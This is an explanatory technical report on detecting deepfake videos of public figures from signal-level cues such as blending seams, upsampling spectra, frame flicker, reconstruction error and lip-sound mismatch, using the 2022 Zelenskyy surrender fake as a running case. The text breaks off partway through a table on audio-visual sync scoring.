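# Detecting deepfake videos of public figures from signal-level cues, and what such detection cannot see

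## What a deepfake detector is asked and how it answers

A deepfake is a video in which artificial intelligence has generated or altered a person's face, voice, speech or whole appearance. The word dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated intimate videos that put one person's face on another's body. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) found that 95.3% of the 659 papers offering a definition still described the transfer of one identity onto another, although current techniques can do much more. Public figures are easy targets because hours of footage of them are online. A deepfake detector is a program that scores how likely a video is to be fake. Many detectors use only the video file and measure traces that generation leaves in the pixels, motion and sound.

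On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers broke into the television channel Ukraine 24. They ran a false surrender message on its news ticker, and a video appeared on its website in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The clip lasted about a minute and the lip movements were passable, according to Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022), but viewers soon pointed out that the accent was wrong. Zelenskyy replied the same day with his own video. According to *Russian War Report* (2022), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, some Russian commenters still thought he had uploaded the surrender in desperation and then changed his mind.

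A viewer who meets such a clip may want to know three separate things: whether the video was generated or altered, whether the person said these words, and whether the clip is being used honestly. The surrender video was synthetic, which the fact-checking team VERIFY showed by finding the photographs behind it. Zelenskyy did not say the words, and he denied them himself. Whether a given copy was used honestly depended on who posted it and why. Twitter said it would remove the clip where people posted it to deceive and leave the same file up where they shared it to expose the fake.

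The answers combine differently for other videos. In April 2022 Ukraine's government and the Ukrainian company Reface released a video of Vladimir Putin walking through Mariupol and describing Russian war crimes. Putin never spoke the words and a program made the picture, but the title openly presented the video as imagined. *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, a study of tweets about deepfakes in the war, counts it among the educational uses of the technology. A recording of a skilled impersonator, by contrast, can mislead viewers without containing any generated material. So can a miscaptioned video, which is authentic footage with a false claim about what, when, where or whom it shows.

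A detector assesses only whether a video was generated or altered. In *Detecting AI-Generated Video*, a survey of 221 works, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should instead judge whether the depicted events actually happened. A newsroom would prefer that judgement, but it is a different task that needs different evidence, because it requires knowledge of times, places and people that the pixels do not contain.

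### Which parts of the frame are synthetic

What a detector can find depends on how much of the frame a model generated. In a face swap, the body, gestures and background come from a real recording of one person, and the face is someone else's. *FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019) describes the deep-learning version, which uses autoencoders, networks that compress a face into a short code and then rebuild it. The two people share one encoder, which compresses the face, but each has a separate decoder, which rebuilds it. To make the fake, the program passes the recorded person's face through the shared encoder and then through the other person's decoder, which produces the other person's face with the recorded person's expression. The program then blends this face into the original frame, so the synthetic pixels sit in one patch with a border.

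A lip-sync fake changes less, keeping real footage of the right speaker and regenerating the mouth to fit new audio. DW's *The deepfakes in the disinformation war* describes a fake of Putin whose makers apparently started from an authentic address from the Kremlin, released on 21 February 2022, and altered the sound and the mouth movements. In such a fake, only the soundtrack and a small area around the lips are synthetic, and the eyes, hands and room are as the camera recorded them.

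A talking-head animation model takes one photograph and a piece of speech and produces a head that moves in time with the speech. The surrender video was close to this. VERIFY traced the face to a still from a press conference on 3 March and found that someone had animated the mouth and set the face on a separate body. The background never moved and exactly matched a photograph from 24 February. Joining the head to another body made Zelenskyy look taller and broader in the shoulders than he did in real appearances behind the same podium.

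In a fully generated video, a model makes every pixel, either from a written description (text-to-video) or from a still picture that serves as the opening frame (image-to-video). Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, built a test collection of such videos in public-speaking settings. They took 271 real five-second clips, had a language model describe each one from four of its frames, and gave the descriptions to seven recent video generators. For three of the generators, they also supplied the first frame of the real clip. This produced 2,420 synthetic counterparts with similar people, rooms and lighting. None of them contains a patch or a border, because there is no original footage underneath. Hou and colleagues explain that local edits leave local traces, that sound and face may not match in re-voiced footage, and that full synthesis shifts the search towards coherence over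 the whole clip.

### From the file to a score

A signal-level cue is a measurable property of a video file's picture, motion or sound that differs between recorded and generated material. Some cues are visible to a careful viewer, such as a blending edge along the jaw or lips that lag behind the voice. Others are statistical patterns that nobody would notice. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "signal-based" for the invisible kind and calls visible flaws "content-based". This report counts both as signal-level cues because a program can measure both.

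Cues that people cannot see matter more as generators improve. Shykula and colleagues showed muted clips to volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, and asked which were real. The volunteers recognised only 25.2% of the fakes made by the image-to-video mode of LTX 2.3, an open-source generator. They also called 24.0% of the genuine clips fake, so they could barely tell the two apart. Three detectors scored the same fakes above real clips 80 to 84% of the time, so they were using cues that the volunteers missed.

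There are two broad ways to turn cues into a score. An engineer can choose a cue in advance and write a program to measure it, or a neural network can learn cues from a large set of labelled examples. According to *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (Boháček and Farid, 2022), hand-designed measurements are harder to defeat by re-encoding a file, but each tends to work on only some kinds of fake. Learned detectors pick up finer detail but often struggle with material unlike their training examples. For heads of state, the paper favours a third approach, a model of one person's mannerisms, which gives evidence about who is moving in the video.

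Most current detectors are learned from labelled videos. *From Single-modal to Multi-modal Facial Deepfake Detection* (Liu, Tao and Zhou, 2024) describes this training mathematically. A video X is a block of numbers of size T × 3 × H × W: T frames, three colour values for each pixel, and H by W pixels in each frame. Each training video has a label Y, real or fake. The detector is a function F with adjustable parameters θ, and training searches for the θ that minimises the average of L(F(X), Y), where L is a penalty that grows as the output moves further from the label. The formula contains no definition of a fake, so the detector learns whatever differences separate the real training videos from the fake ones.

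Most detectors are still trained on FaceForensics++, a dataset from 2019. Rössler and colleagues collected 1,000 real YouTube clips for it, and the finished set adds 4,000 fakes made from those clips by four methods of face swapping and expression transfer. New detectors trained on it include those in *DBCF* (2026) and *Revisiting Cross-Reconstruction for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026), and so were all nine detectors that Shykula and colleagues tested.

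Once training is over, the path from a video to its score is short. GenD, the detector that Yermakov and colleagues built, follows a typical one:

1. It takes 32 frames at even intervals through the video.
2. In each frame it finds the largest face, rotates it to a standard position and draws a box around it.
3. It widens the box by a factor of 1.3, cuts out the contents and resizes them to 224 × 224 pixels.
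4. A neural network converts each cut-out into a probability that it is fake, a number between 0 and 1.
5. The average of the 32 numbers is the score for the video.

Each step discards something. The crop removes most of the body and the room, so GenD would never receive the frozen background that helped to give the surrender video away. It also ignores the sound. Because the final step is an average, the 32 frames could come in any order and the score would not change, which rules out any cue that consists in how one frame follows another. (Temporal detectors, a separate family, take sequences of frames for this reason.)

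Averaging can also hide a short edit. Suppose a forger alters one sentence in a long speech, so that only 4 of the 32 sampled frames contain synthetic pixels. If those four score 0.95 and the other 28 score 0.10, the video's score is (4 × 0.95 + 28 × 0.10) / 32, or about 0.21, which most users would take to mean that the video is real.

### From a score to a verdict

To turn a detector's score into a verdict, the user picks a threshold and calls every video at or above it fake and every video below it real. *Deepfake* (Altuncu, Franqueira and Li, 2024) gives the standard terms for the outcomes. A true positive is a fake video called fake, and a false positive is a real video called fake. The true positive rate is the share of all fake videos that are called fake, and the false positive rate is the share of all real videos that are called fake.

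Take six clips of a politician, three real and three fake. The detector gives the real ones 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, and the fakes 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. The verdicts depend on where the threshold lies:

| Threshold | Fakes caught | Real clips called fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.65 | 2 of 3 | none |
| 0.80 | 1 of 3 | none |

No threshold catches every fake without also flagging a genuine clip, because one real video scored higher than one fake. The user has to choose which error to tolerate. Boháček and Farid (2022), in *Protecting world leaders against deep fakes using facial, gestural, and vocal mannerisms*, measured this trade-off on the surrender video, using a program that compares facial movements with those in authentic footage of Zelenskyy. With the threshold set to pass 95% of genuine ten-second segments, the program caught 90% of the fake's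 segments. With the threshold set to pass 99.9%, it caught 75%.

Boháček and Farid also tested a general-purpose detector, the best program from the 2019–2020 Deepfake Detection Challenge, and it did far worse on the same video. It was 93.5% accurate on genuine footage of Zelenskyy but only 1.7% accurate on the surrender video, a fake that Ukrainians had ridiculed for its poor picture and sound. Someone relying on that program would have judged the video genuine. How far to trust any single verdict also depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among the videos a detector is given.

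### AUC, and how it can fall below 50%

Researchers usually compare detectors without choosing a threshold, by reporting the AUC (area under the curve). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake above a randomly chosen real video.

AUC is the share of fake-real pairs in which the fake scores higher. Three fakes and three real clips make nine pairs. The fakes at 0.70 and 0.90 each score higher than all three real clips, which gives six pairs. The fake at 0.40 scores higher than the real clips at 0.10 and 0.30 but lower than the one at 0.60, which adds two. The detector's AUC is therefore 8/9, or 89%. Perfect ranking gives 100%, and random scores would average 50%.

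Since AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a high value does not guarantee good verdicts. If three fakes scored 0.40, 0.42 and 0.45 and three real clips scored 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, the AUC would be 100%, but a user with the threshold at 0.50 would miss every fake.

An AUC below 50% means that real videos tend to get higher fake scores than the fakes do. Suppose the real clips still score 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, and three fakes from a new generator score 0.05, 0.20 and 0.40. The fakes outscore none, one and two of the real clips respectively, which is three of nine pairs, so the AUC is 33%. Altuncu and colleagues state that no classifier can have an AUC below 50%, because one can always reverse its output and get 100% minus the old figure, here 67%. Medical statistics has the same convention. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis*, a guide for clinicians, treats a value under 50% as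 a mistake to fix by changing the direction of the test.

Reversing a detector's scores works only when the person doing it already knows which videos are fake. Training fixes the direction of the scores, so that a higher score means "more like the fakes in the training set", and that direction stays the same on new kinds of video. Shykula and colleagues report that a detector named Effort had an AUC of 13.6% on text-to-video clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, a commercial generator from SpaceXAI. One plausible reason is that very clean synthetic footage contains even less of what the network had learned to associate with face swaps than ordinary camera footage does. Reversing Effort's scores would raise that AUC to 86.4%. On text-to-video clips from another generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, Effort's AUC was 68.8%, and reversal would lower it to 31.2%. A journalist with one suspicious clip does not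 know which generator made it, if any did, and so cannot tell whether a low score suggests that the clip is real or fake.

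## Traces in the picture: seams, spectra and flicker

Effort, the detector that ranked Grok Imagine's clips below real ones, learned its cues from FaceForensics++. Those cues come from particular steps in altering a real face, so a generator that skips those steps does not leave them, though it may leave others. A fake video can show a seam around a pasted face, patterns from the layers that enlarge an image inside a generator, or odd changes from frame to frame. A newer method measures the error that remains when a second model rebuilds the video.

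### Seams around a pasted face

Most early face-swap detectors learned to recognize flaws left by the step that generates the new face, and those flaws vary from one program to the next. *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* (2019), by researchers at Peking University and Microsoft, focused instead on the step that blends the face into the frame, because most programs of the time shared it.

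Blending is a weighted average. For each pixel, the program computes

blended = M · source + (1 − M) · target

The source is the generated face, the target is the original frame, and M is a mask that holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. M is 1 in the middle of the pasted face and 0 in the background. It is called a soft mask because it falls gradually from 1 to 0 in a narrow band between them, where a sudden jump would leave a visible edge.

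The face X-ray is a second picture, B, computed as B = 4M(1 − M). The table shows values for a few pixels across the band, with a source brightness of 200 and a target brightness of 100.

| Position | M | Blended brightness | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Outer part of the band | 0.25 | 125 | 0.75 |
| Middle of the band | 0.5 | 150 | 1 |
| Inner part of the band | 0.75 | 175 | 0.75 |
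| Inside the pasted face | 1 | 200 | 0 |

M(1 − M) never exceeds 0.25, so the factor of 4 scales B to between 0 and 1. Drawn as an image, B is a bright line along the seam on a black background. If M jumped straight from 0 to 1, B would be 0 at every pixel, so the researchers blur hard masks slightly before applying the formula.

Someone checking a suspicious video does not have M, so a neural network has to estimate B from the picture alone. It can do this because the two sides of the seam come from different sources. A camera's sensor adds noise, its software fills in missing colour values in a regular pattern, and compression leaves a grid of blocks. These marks look much the same everywhere within one recording, but a pasted face has different ones, and the change happens at the seam even where the program has matched the colours.

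The network can learn this without any deepfakes. For each real face, a program searched other real videos for the 100 faces with the closest landmarks (points such as the eye corners and the chin). It picked one at random, matched its average colour to the first face and pasted it in. Because the program chose the mask, it could compute the correct B for every example. It also deformed the masks at random to cover fakes that change a smaller area, such as lip-sync fakes, which have their seam around the mouth.

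This training helped most on fakes from unfamiliar programs. Xception, a general image-recognition network trained on fakes from a single face-swapping method, distinguished that method's fakes from real footage almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.38%. On fakes from a different method, its AUC was 49.13%, no better than guessing. Face X-ray, trained only on blended real faces, scored between 98.1% and 99.2% on all four methods in FaceForensics++. On Celeb-DF, a collection of more polished celebrity face swaps, it scored 74.76%, or 80.58% when its training also included actual deepfakes.

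The published figures are probably too high. *Passive Deepfake Detection* (Nguyen-Le, Tran and colleagues, 2024) compares them with results from DeepfakeBench, which tests detectors under uniform conditions. In those tests, Face X-ray's AUC was 67.86% on Celeb-DF and 63.26% on the Deepfake Detection Challenge videos, for which the original paper had reported 80.92%. Face X-ray's AUC also varied with the blending method, from 99.46% on fakes that used the weighted average above to 94.62% on fakes that used Poisson blending, which smooths brightness changes across the join.

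### Training on a face blended with itself

Pasting one person's face onto another's often produces an obvious mismatch, and a detector that trains on obvious mismatches may miss subtle ones. Shiohara and Yamasaki (2022), in *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images*, made harder examples from a single real photograph:

1. Copy the photograph. Change the colours, brightness or sharpness of one copy, then slightly resize and shift the copy that will supply the face.
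2. Draw a mask around the face, deform it at random and soften its edge. In half of the cases, also scale it down by a factor of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, so that the pasted face is partly transparent.
3. Blend the two copies with the mask.

The result shows the same person with the same expression. Its only faults are a faint seam and slight differences between the face and its surroundings, the same faults a good face swap would have. The examples also take less computation to make, because there is no need to search for a matching face.

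A detector trained this way on 720 real videos from FaceForensics++ reached an AUC of 93.18% on Celeb-DF. Shiohara and Yamasaki then removed steps from the recipe to see which ones mattered. Removing the changes of colour and sharpness lowered the Celeb-DF score to 70.68%, but raised the score on FFIW, a collection of videos that show several people, from 84.83% to 88.31%. Removing the resizing and shifting lowered the FFIW score to 74.69%. Different deepfake programs leave different mismatches, and the recipe works because it contains several of them. The full recipe still reached an AUC of only 72.42% on the Deepfake Detection Challenge videos, many of which are degraded by noise and compression.

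Later work kept this approach but changed the network's input. *FSBI* (2024) applies a wavelet transform to each self-blended image, separating coarse structure from fine detail, before the network classifies it. Hou and colleagues list *FreqBlender* (2024), which blends the frequency content of faces.

Seam detection doesn't help with a fully generated frame. If a model makes every pixel, M is 1 everywhere, so B = 4 × 1 × 0 = 0 everywhere. An untouched recording has M = 0 everywhere, which also gives B = 0. A perfect seam detector would therefore return the same blank map for a camera recording and a text-to-video clip. Shiohara and Yamasaki's detector had an AUC of 69.11% on a set of 20,000 images that mixed real faces with faces from StyleGAN, which generates whole portraits.

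The Face X-ray paper acknowledged this limit in 2019 but argued that it mattered little for fake news. A video of someone saying things they never said would usually need blending, according to the paper, because no system could generate a realistic picture with the desired background from nothing. Text-to-video and image-to-video models now do this routinely, as the synthetic speakers in the DF26 collection show. Seams also occur in video made without AI. A studio that places a presenter in front of a virtual background blends two pictures with the same formula, so a detector sensitive to seams in general could flag the broadcast.

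### Patterns from enlarging an image

Fully generated frames can still carry traces in their fine detail. The Fourier transform brings these out by rewriting a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe slow changes across the frame, such as a wall that gets darker towards one side, and high frequencies describe changes between neighbouring pixels. The strengths of the waves make up the picture's spectrum.

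Image generators usually compute a small grid of numbers and then enlarge it in stages, often doubling the width and height each time. This enlargement is called upsampling. One common method inserts a zero after every value and then fills the gaps with a weighted average of the neighbours. Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, proved that inserting the zeros repeats the small grid's spectrum at higher frequencies.

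Take a row of N values, x(0) to x(N − 1). Its spectrum is

X(k) = Σ x(n) · e^(−2πikn/N)

where the sum runs over all n from 0 to N − 1. After the zeros go in, the row has 2N values, and the old value x(n) sits at position 2n. The zeros add nothing to the sum, so the new spectrum is

X′(k) = Σ x(n) · e^(−2πik(2n)/(2N)) = X(k)

At frequency k + N, each term gains an extra factor of e^(−2πin), which equals 1 for every whole number n. So X′(k + N) = X(k) as well, and the new spectrum is two copies of the old one, end to end. For example, the row (3, 1) has the spectrum (4, 2). Inserting zeros gives (3, 0, 1, 0), which has the spectrum (4, 2, 4, 2).

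When a generator enlarges an image, it creates a second copy of the image's spectrum among the high frequencies, where a photograph would have its own fine detail. An averaging step afterwards is supposed to remove the copy, but in many generators training sets the weights of that average, and nothing guarantees that they remove it completely. The remainder appears as a faint checkerboard in the picture. In the spectrum of one generated face, Zhang and colleagues found bright spots a quarter and three quarters of the way across, which they traced to two successive enlargements. A stronger filter would remove the spots, but it would also blur the picture, and the blur would distinguish it from a photograph.

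Generators can leave too much or too little fine detail in an image, depending on how they enlarge it, a step called upsampling. *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021) found that inserting zeros tends to produce a peak at the highest frequencies, while copying the nearest pixel or interpolating smoothly between pixels tends to leave too little fine detail. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) trained three versions of StyleGAN on photographs of bedrooms, each with a different upsampling method, and found that the severity of the spectral pattern depended on the method. The last upsampling step probably matters most. *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2021) reasons that earlier layers work on grids too coarse to represent the highest frequencies. However, the frequency-bias study concluded that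 upsampling could not account for all the differences between real and generated spectra.

To measure the trace, a program computes the spectrum of a frame and passes it to a classifier. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, attributes to Durall and colleagues a version that first condenses the two-dimensional spectrum into a single curve. Zhang and colleagues used the full spectrum of each colour channel. They trained one classifier on ordinary pixels and another on spectra, using only pictures of horses, some real and some generated from photographs of zebras. They tested both on 14 subjects, from oranges to paintings by Monet. The pixel classifier averaged 81.2% accuracy and the spectrum classifier 92.9%.

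The program AutoGAN makes it possible to train a classifier without any fakes from the generator under test. It passes real pictures through a network with the same kind of enlarging layers, which adds the pattern but leaves each picture otherwise nearly unchanged. A spectrum classifier trained on horse pictures made this way averaged 94.0%. However, spectrum classifiers trained on horses did little or no better than guessing on satellite images, whose regular rows of small buildings have an unusual spectrum of their own. A spectrum classifier trained on apples averaged 57.1%, worse than the pixel version, because heavy compression had already removed much of the fine detail from the original photographs.

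The makers of a generator can also suppress the trace. Durall and colleagues proposed adding a term to the generator's training objective:

L_final = L_generator + λ · L_spectral

The second term is a penalty, weighted by λ, that grows as the generated spectrum differs more from that of real pictures. In the frequency-bias study, a penalty of this kind removed the peak caused by zero insertion but helped less with smooth interpolation.

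These experiments used still images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a second network that tries to tell its output from real pictures. Current systems differ, and *Interpol review of detection of AI-generated image and video deepfakes, 2022-2025* (van Lierop, Najdenkoska and colleagues, 2026) gives a central place to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then enlarges to full size. The decoder still upsamples, but there is no reason to expect spots in the places where Zhang and colleagues found them.

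The spectral trace covers the whole frame in a fully generated video, only the face in a face swap, and only the area around the mouth in a lip-sync fake. In a face swap, resizing the generated face to fit the head may smear the trace. Hou and colleagues report that such single-frame cues need little computation and suit short clips, but that later processing easily disturbs them. The most common such processing is video compression, which discards fine detail first.

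### Noise from a sensor and noise from a generator

Subtracting a smoothed copy of a frame from the frame itself leaves a residual of noise and sharp edges. In camera footage, the residual includes noise from the sensor and a repeating pattern left by the way colours are estimated. Each point on a typical sensor records only red, green or blue, and software estimates the other two colours from neighbouring points. The pattern repeats because the colours alternate in a fixed arrangement on the sensor.

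A generated frame has never passed through a sensor, so its noise residual reflects what the generator learned about how noise looks, along with any pattern from upsampling. A face swap has camera noise in the body and the room and generator noise in the face, and a program can look for that mismatch within a single frame. A fully generated frame has no such contrast, so the program has to recognise that the camera's pattern is missing. This is weaker evidence, because phones remove noise from real recordings and compression removes more.

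### Flicker, drift and stillness

An autoencoder face swap converts a video one frame at a time. Its small errors may differ from one frame to the next, so skin tone or the edge of the patch may flicker even when the person is sitting still. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Spatial Frequency*, describe borders in the skin that appear and then vanish.

Identity drift is slower than flicker. Over several seconds, the face in a generated clip may turn into a slightly different one, because there is no real head to hold it constant. A program can measure drift with a face-recognition network, which turns each face into a list of numbers, by comparing the lists from early and late frames. Turning the head also changes the numbers, so the comparison only makes sense between frames with a similar pose. A face swap follows a real head, so it is more likely to flicker than to drift. Many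 video generators contain layers that link each frame to others, which reduces flicker but may still let the face change gradually.

Kim and colleagues measure flicker with a Fourier transform over time. Their program subtracts a smoothed copy from each of 32 consecutive frames, which removes the main shapes and keeps the fine variation, and converts the remainder to grey. It then takes one pixel position and computes the spectrum of its 32 values in order. For example, if the value at a spot near the eye repeats the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0, it completes eight cycles in 32 frames, so its spectrum has a single peak, of height 16, at frequency 8. At 25 frames a second, that is a flicker of about six cycles a second. A spot that never changes has nothing in its spectrum above frequency 0.

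Repeating the calculation for every pixel gives 16 maps, one for each frequency, which show where on the face each speed of flicker is strong. Earlier detectors computed the spatial spectrum of each frame and stacked the results. This spectrum combines all positions, so a small area of flicker beside one eye barely affects it.

To test the cue by itself, Kim and colleagues trained a small network on these maps, using three of the four kinds of fake in FaceForensics++, and tested it on the fourth. Its AUC averaged 90.3% over the four possible combinations, compared with 77.9% for Xception, which works on ordinary frames, and 71.1% for a detector based on spatial spectra. Restricting the network to a small patch around the left eye raised its average to 93.2%. The best patch varied with the kind of fake, and was the nose for autoencoder face swaps and the lips for NeuralTextures, a method that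 transfers expressions.

The finished detector also chooses five regions of the face for closer analysis and adds a three-dimensional network, which processes several frames together. After training on FaceForensics++, it averaged an AUC of 92.2% on five other collections. It is unclear how much of this performance comes from flicker. When Kim and colleagues left out the three-dimensional network and kept only the frequency features, the AUC on Celeb-DF was 59.7%. AltFreezing, a rival detector that uses no Fourier transform, averaged 91.1% on the same five collections. The flicker maps transferred well between fakes made from the same original videos but poorly to new footage, and their contribution to the finished detector is modest. Heavy compression also sharply lowers the detector's scores.

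A simpler measure needs no training at all. D3, a detector from 2025, computes for each pixel

x(t) − 2x(t − 1) + x(t − 2)

where x(t) is the brightness in frame t. The result is the change in the rate of change, a kind of acceleration. A pixel that goes 100, 110, 120 gives 120 − 220 + 100 = 0, because the brightness rises steadily. A pixel that goes 100, 110, 105 gives −15. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection*, show this signal for real clips and for clips from two generators, Sora and AnimateDiff. In the real clips it appears in the background as well as on the moving subject, probably because sensors add fresh noise to every frame and cameras are rarely quite still. In the generated clips it gathers on the subject. The sign of a fake here is a background that is too calm, much like the frozen room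 in the Zelenskyy surrender video.

Some fakes flicker and others are unnaturally steady, so a detector that assumes one of these faults has trouble with the other. Jiang and colleagues tested a detector called Over-Coherence, which treats unusual consistency over time as a sign of generation. On GenVideo, which includes clips from older generators such as ModelScope and Gen-2, its AUC averaged 23.66%, meaning it usually scored real videos as more suspicious than fakes. On HRFVideo, which contains highly realistic clips from recent generators such as Seedance, it averaged 75.18%. By this detector's measure, the older fakes tended to be less consistent than real footage and the newer ones more consistent. The real videos may also differ between the collections, so the generators may not be the only cause. D3's AUC fell from 97.40% on GenVideo to 64.71% on HRFVideo.

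### What a second model fails to reproduce

A detector can pass the video through a generative model and examine the errors in its output, without defining a fault in advance. The model is usually a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses a video into a much smaller set of numbers and rebuilds it. If x is the video and R(x) is the rebuilt version, the reconstruction error is x − R(x), with one value for every pixel and colour in every frame. The method does not need a seam, so it can work on fully generated video.

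The method assumes that generated and recorded videos lose different things when a model rebuilds them. Jiang and colleagues state that generated clips tend to leave larger errors. Early work on still images started from the opposite expectation, that generated images would be rebuilt more accurately because they came from a similar model. Jiang and colleagues' detector does not depend on which kind leaves larger errors, because a classifier learns from labelled examples what the errors look like in each.

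A November 2026 study changes two things about earlier detectors that rely on the errors a variational autoencoder (VAE) makes when it rebuilds a video. Those detectors used a fixed VAE, trained to rebuild videos well rather than to produce errors that separate real videos from fake ones, so the errors for real and fake videos could look alike. They also treated the errors mostly as separate pictures, and added a second network that analysed the original video to cover changes over time.

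Jiang and colleagues start from the VAE of Wan2.1, an open-source video generator, and freeze its original weights. They add small adjustments to eight of its layers and train them together with the classifier, using one shared penalty for wrong answers. This shifts the VAE towards errors that are easier to classify. In the study's illustrated example, training changes the error pattern more visibly for the real clip than for the two generated ones.

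The classifier then works on the sequence of errors and never receives the original video. Writing r(t) for the error in frame t, its first layer computes

W₁ ∗ r(t) + W₂ ∗ r(t − 1) + W₃ ∗ r(t − 2)

Each W is a small filter with trained weights, and ∗ means sliding the filter across the picture. If the three filters multiplied the errors by 1, −2 and 1, the layer would compute D3's acceleration formula, applied to errors instead of pixels. Training can find better combinations. The program samples only two frames a second, nine in all, so three neighbouring errors span a full second. At that rate it cannot follow flicker at six cycles a second, as in the example above, but it can pick up slower irregularities in how the error changes.

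The detector trained on 139,002 videos. Half were real clips from Kinetics-400, a collection of people performing everyday actions, and half were made by text-to-video models. The tests covered more than 30 sets of synthetic videos in five collections, none of which the detector had trained on. Its average AUC was above 99% on EvalCrafter, GenVideo and VideoPhy, where most of the clips come from older generators. On the two harder collections, it averaged 97.54% on FakeParts, which has clips from generators such as Veo 2 and CogVideoX, and 94.36% on HRFVideo. The best of the 11 rival detectors reached 96.10% and 90.71% on the same two.

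Within HRFVideo, the scores ranged from 90.12% for clips from StepVideo to 97.94% for clips from Wan2.1. The detector contains Wan2.1's own VAE, which could give it an advantage on those clips, but they may simply be easier to detect, since DeMamba also did best on them, with 97.43%, without that VAE.

The results look weaker on average precision, which Jiang and colleagues also report. It summarises, over all thresholds, the share of flagged videos that are fake. On HRFVideo it was 82.46%, barely above DeMamba's 81.81%, and for StepVideo it was 65.03%. A detector with an AUC of 90% can still raise many false alarms among the videos it scores highest.

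When the detector was rebuilt with one part changed at a time, freezing the VAE caused the largest loss, lowering the AUC on HRFVideo from 94.36% to 80.77%. Classifying each frame's error separately and averaging the results gave 90.96%, and replacing the learned filters with the fixed 1, −2, 1 formula gave 90.07%. Most of the gain therefore came from training the VAE, and a smaller part from using the order of the frames.

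Jiang and colleagues then tested the detector on compressed video without retraining it. They re-encoded both real and fake videos with H.264, a very common codec, at three CRF settings, where a higher number discards more detail.

| Treatment | FakeParts, average AUC | HRFVideo, average AUC | HRFVideo, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added compression | 97.35% | 94.50% | 83.47% |
| H.264, CRF 18 | 96.93% | 94.05% | 81.58% |
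| H.264, CRF 23 | 97.06% | 93.48% | 80.23% |
| H.264, CRF 28 | 96.95% | 92.76% | 78.71% |

The scores on FakeParts hardly moved, and those on HRFVideo declined slowly. Saving the individual frames as JPEG images, another form of compression, raised the AUC slightly on both collections. By contrast, Face X-ray's AUC on FaceForensics++ was 87.35% after light compression and 61.6% after heavy compression. The newer detector probably holds up better because it never uses the finest detail. Before analysis, it shrinks each frame to at most the number of pixels in a 448 × 448 image, about a tenth of a full high-definition frame.

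When real and fake videos come from different sources, a detector can learn to tell the sources apart, for example by how each website compresses its files. Giving both groups the same extra compression reduces that risk, and the stable scores suggest that compression was not the main cue. Other differences remain, because the real clips in these collections do not match the fakes in subject, framing or camera work. DF26 controls for this much better by matching real and synthetic speakers, but the November study did not use it. The study also did not use any collection devoted to speeches, so its figures do not show how well the detector would work on a politician at a podium.

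The detector takes about 0.12 seconds per video on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with about 26 seconds for DIVID, an earlier detector in the same family. Jiang and colleagues note that the detector cannot show which part of a video is synthetic when an editor has regenerated only one region, as in a lip-sync fake.

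## Mismatch between the mouth and the voice

A lip-sync fake of a politician keeps nearly all of the original footage. If the regenerated mouth and chin fill 200 × 120 pixels of a 1920 × 1080 frame, they cover about 1.2% of the picture. Face recognition still identifies the right person, and the lighting and camera noise are authentic almost everywhere. The edit can also be short, since changing one word may reverse the meaning of a speech.

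Detectors that look for flaws across the whole face often miss the small changes in lip-sync fakes. *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 existing detectors on three collections of these fakes. One detector, NPR, which looks for traces of upsampling, had AUCs of 14.4%, 44.0% and 74.1% on the three collections, so its scores did not reliably identify fakes. Other detectors focus on the mouth, and most of them test whether the visible lips could have produced the sound.

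### Lips that have to close

A phoneme is a unit of sound in speech, and a viseme is the mouth shape that goes with it. English speakers close their lips completely to say m, b or p. *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Phoneme-Viseme Mismatches* (Agarwal, Farid and colleagues, 2020) describes a test for this closure. A program aligns the transcript with the soundtrack to find each m, b and p, then checks whether the lips meet in the matching frames. A real speaker closes the lips four times when saying "Both banks must pay", whereas an early lip-sync program might leave a gap.

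A journalist can repeat this check by stepping through a clip, and can easily explain the result to readers. However, a closure may last only two or three frames at 25 frames a second, and blur or a turned head can hide it. Wav2Lip, a widely used lip-sync program from 2020, was trained against a second network that penalised it for mouth movements out of sync with the sound. According to She and colleagues, recent diffusion-based generators have reduced these mismatches further. Lips that stay open during a clear b sound can still expose a crude fake, but closing on time is now only weak evidence that a video is real.

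### Scoring the sound against the lips

A neural network can learn how sound and lips go together from real videos, without a list of phonemes. Shahzad, Hashmi and colleagues (2026), in *SAVe*, use a typical version. One network turns each short slice of sound into a list of numbers, a(i), and another does the same for the mouth in the matching frame, v(i). A further network computes a score s(a, v), which is high when the two fit. The program then compares the true pair with pairs that combine the same sound with nearby frames:

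p(i) = exp(s(a(i), v(i))) / Σ exp(s(a(i), v(j)))

The sum runs over the frames j near i, including i itself. Training on real videos uses the penalty −ln p(i), which shrinks as p(i) approaches 1. The table gives made-up scores for a neighbourhood of three frames.

| Case | Score with own frame | Scores with the two neighbours | p(i) | −ln p(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
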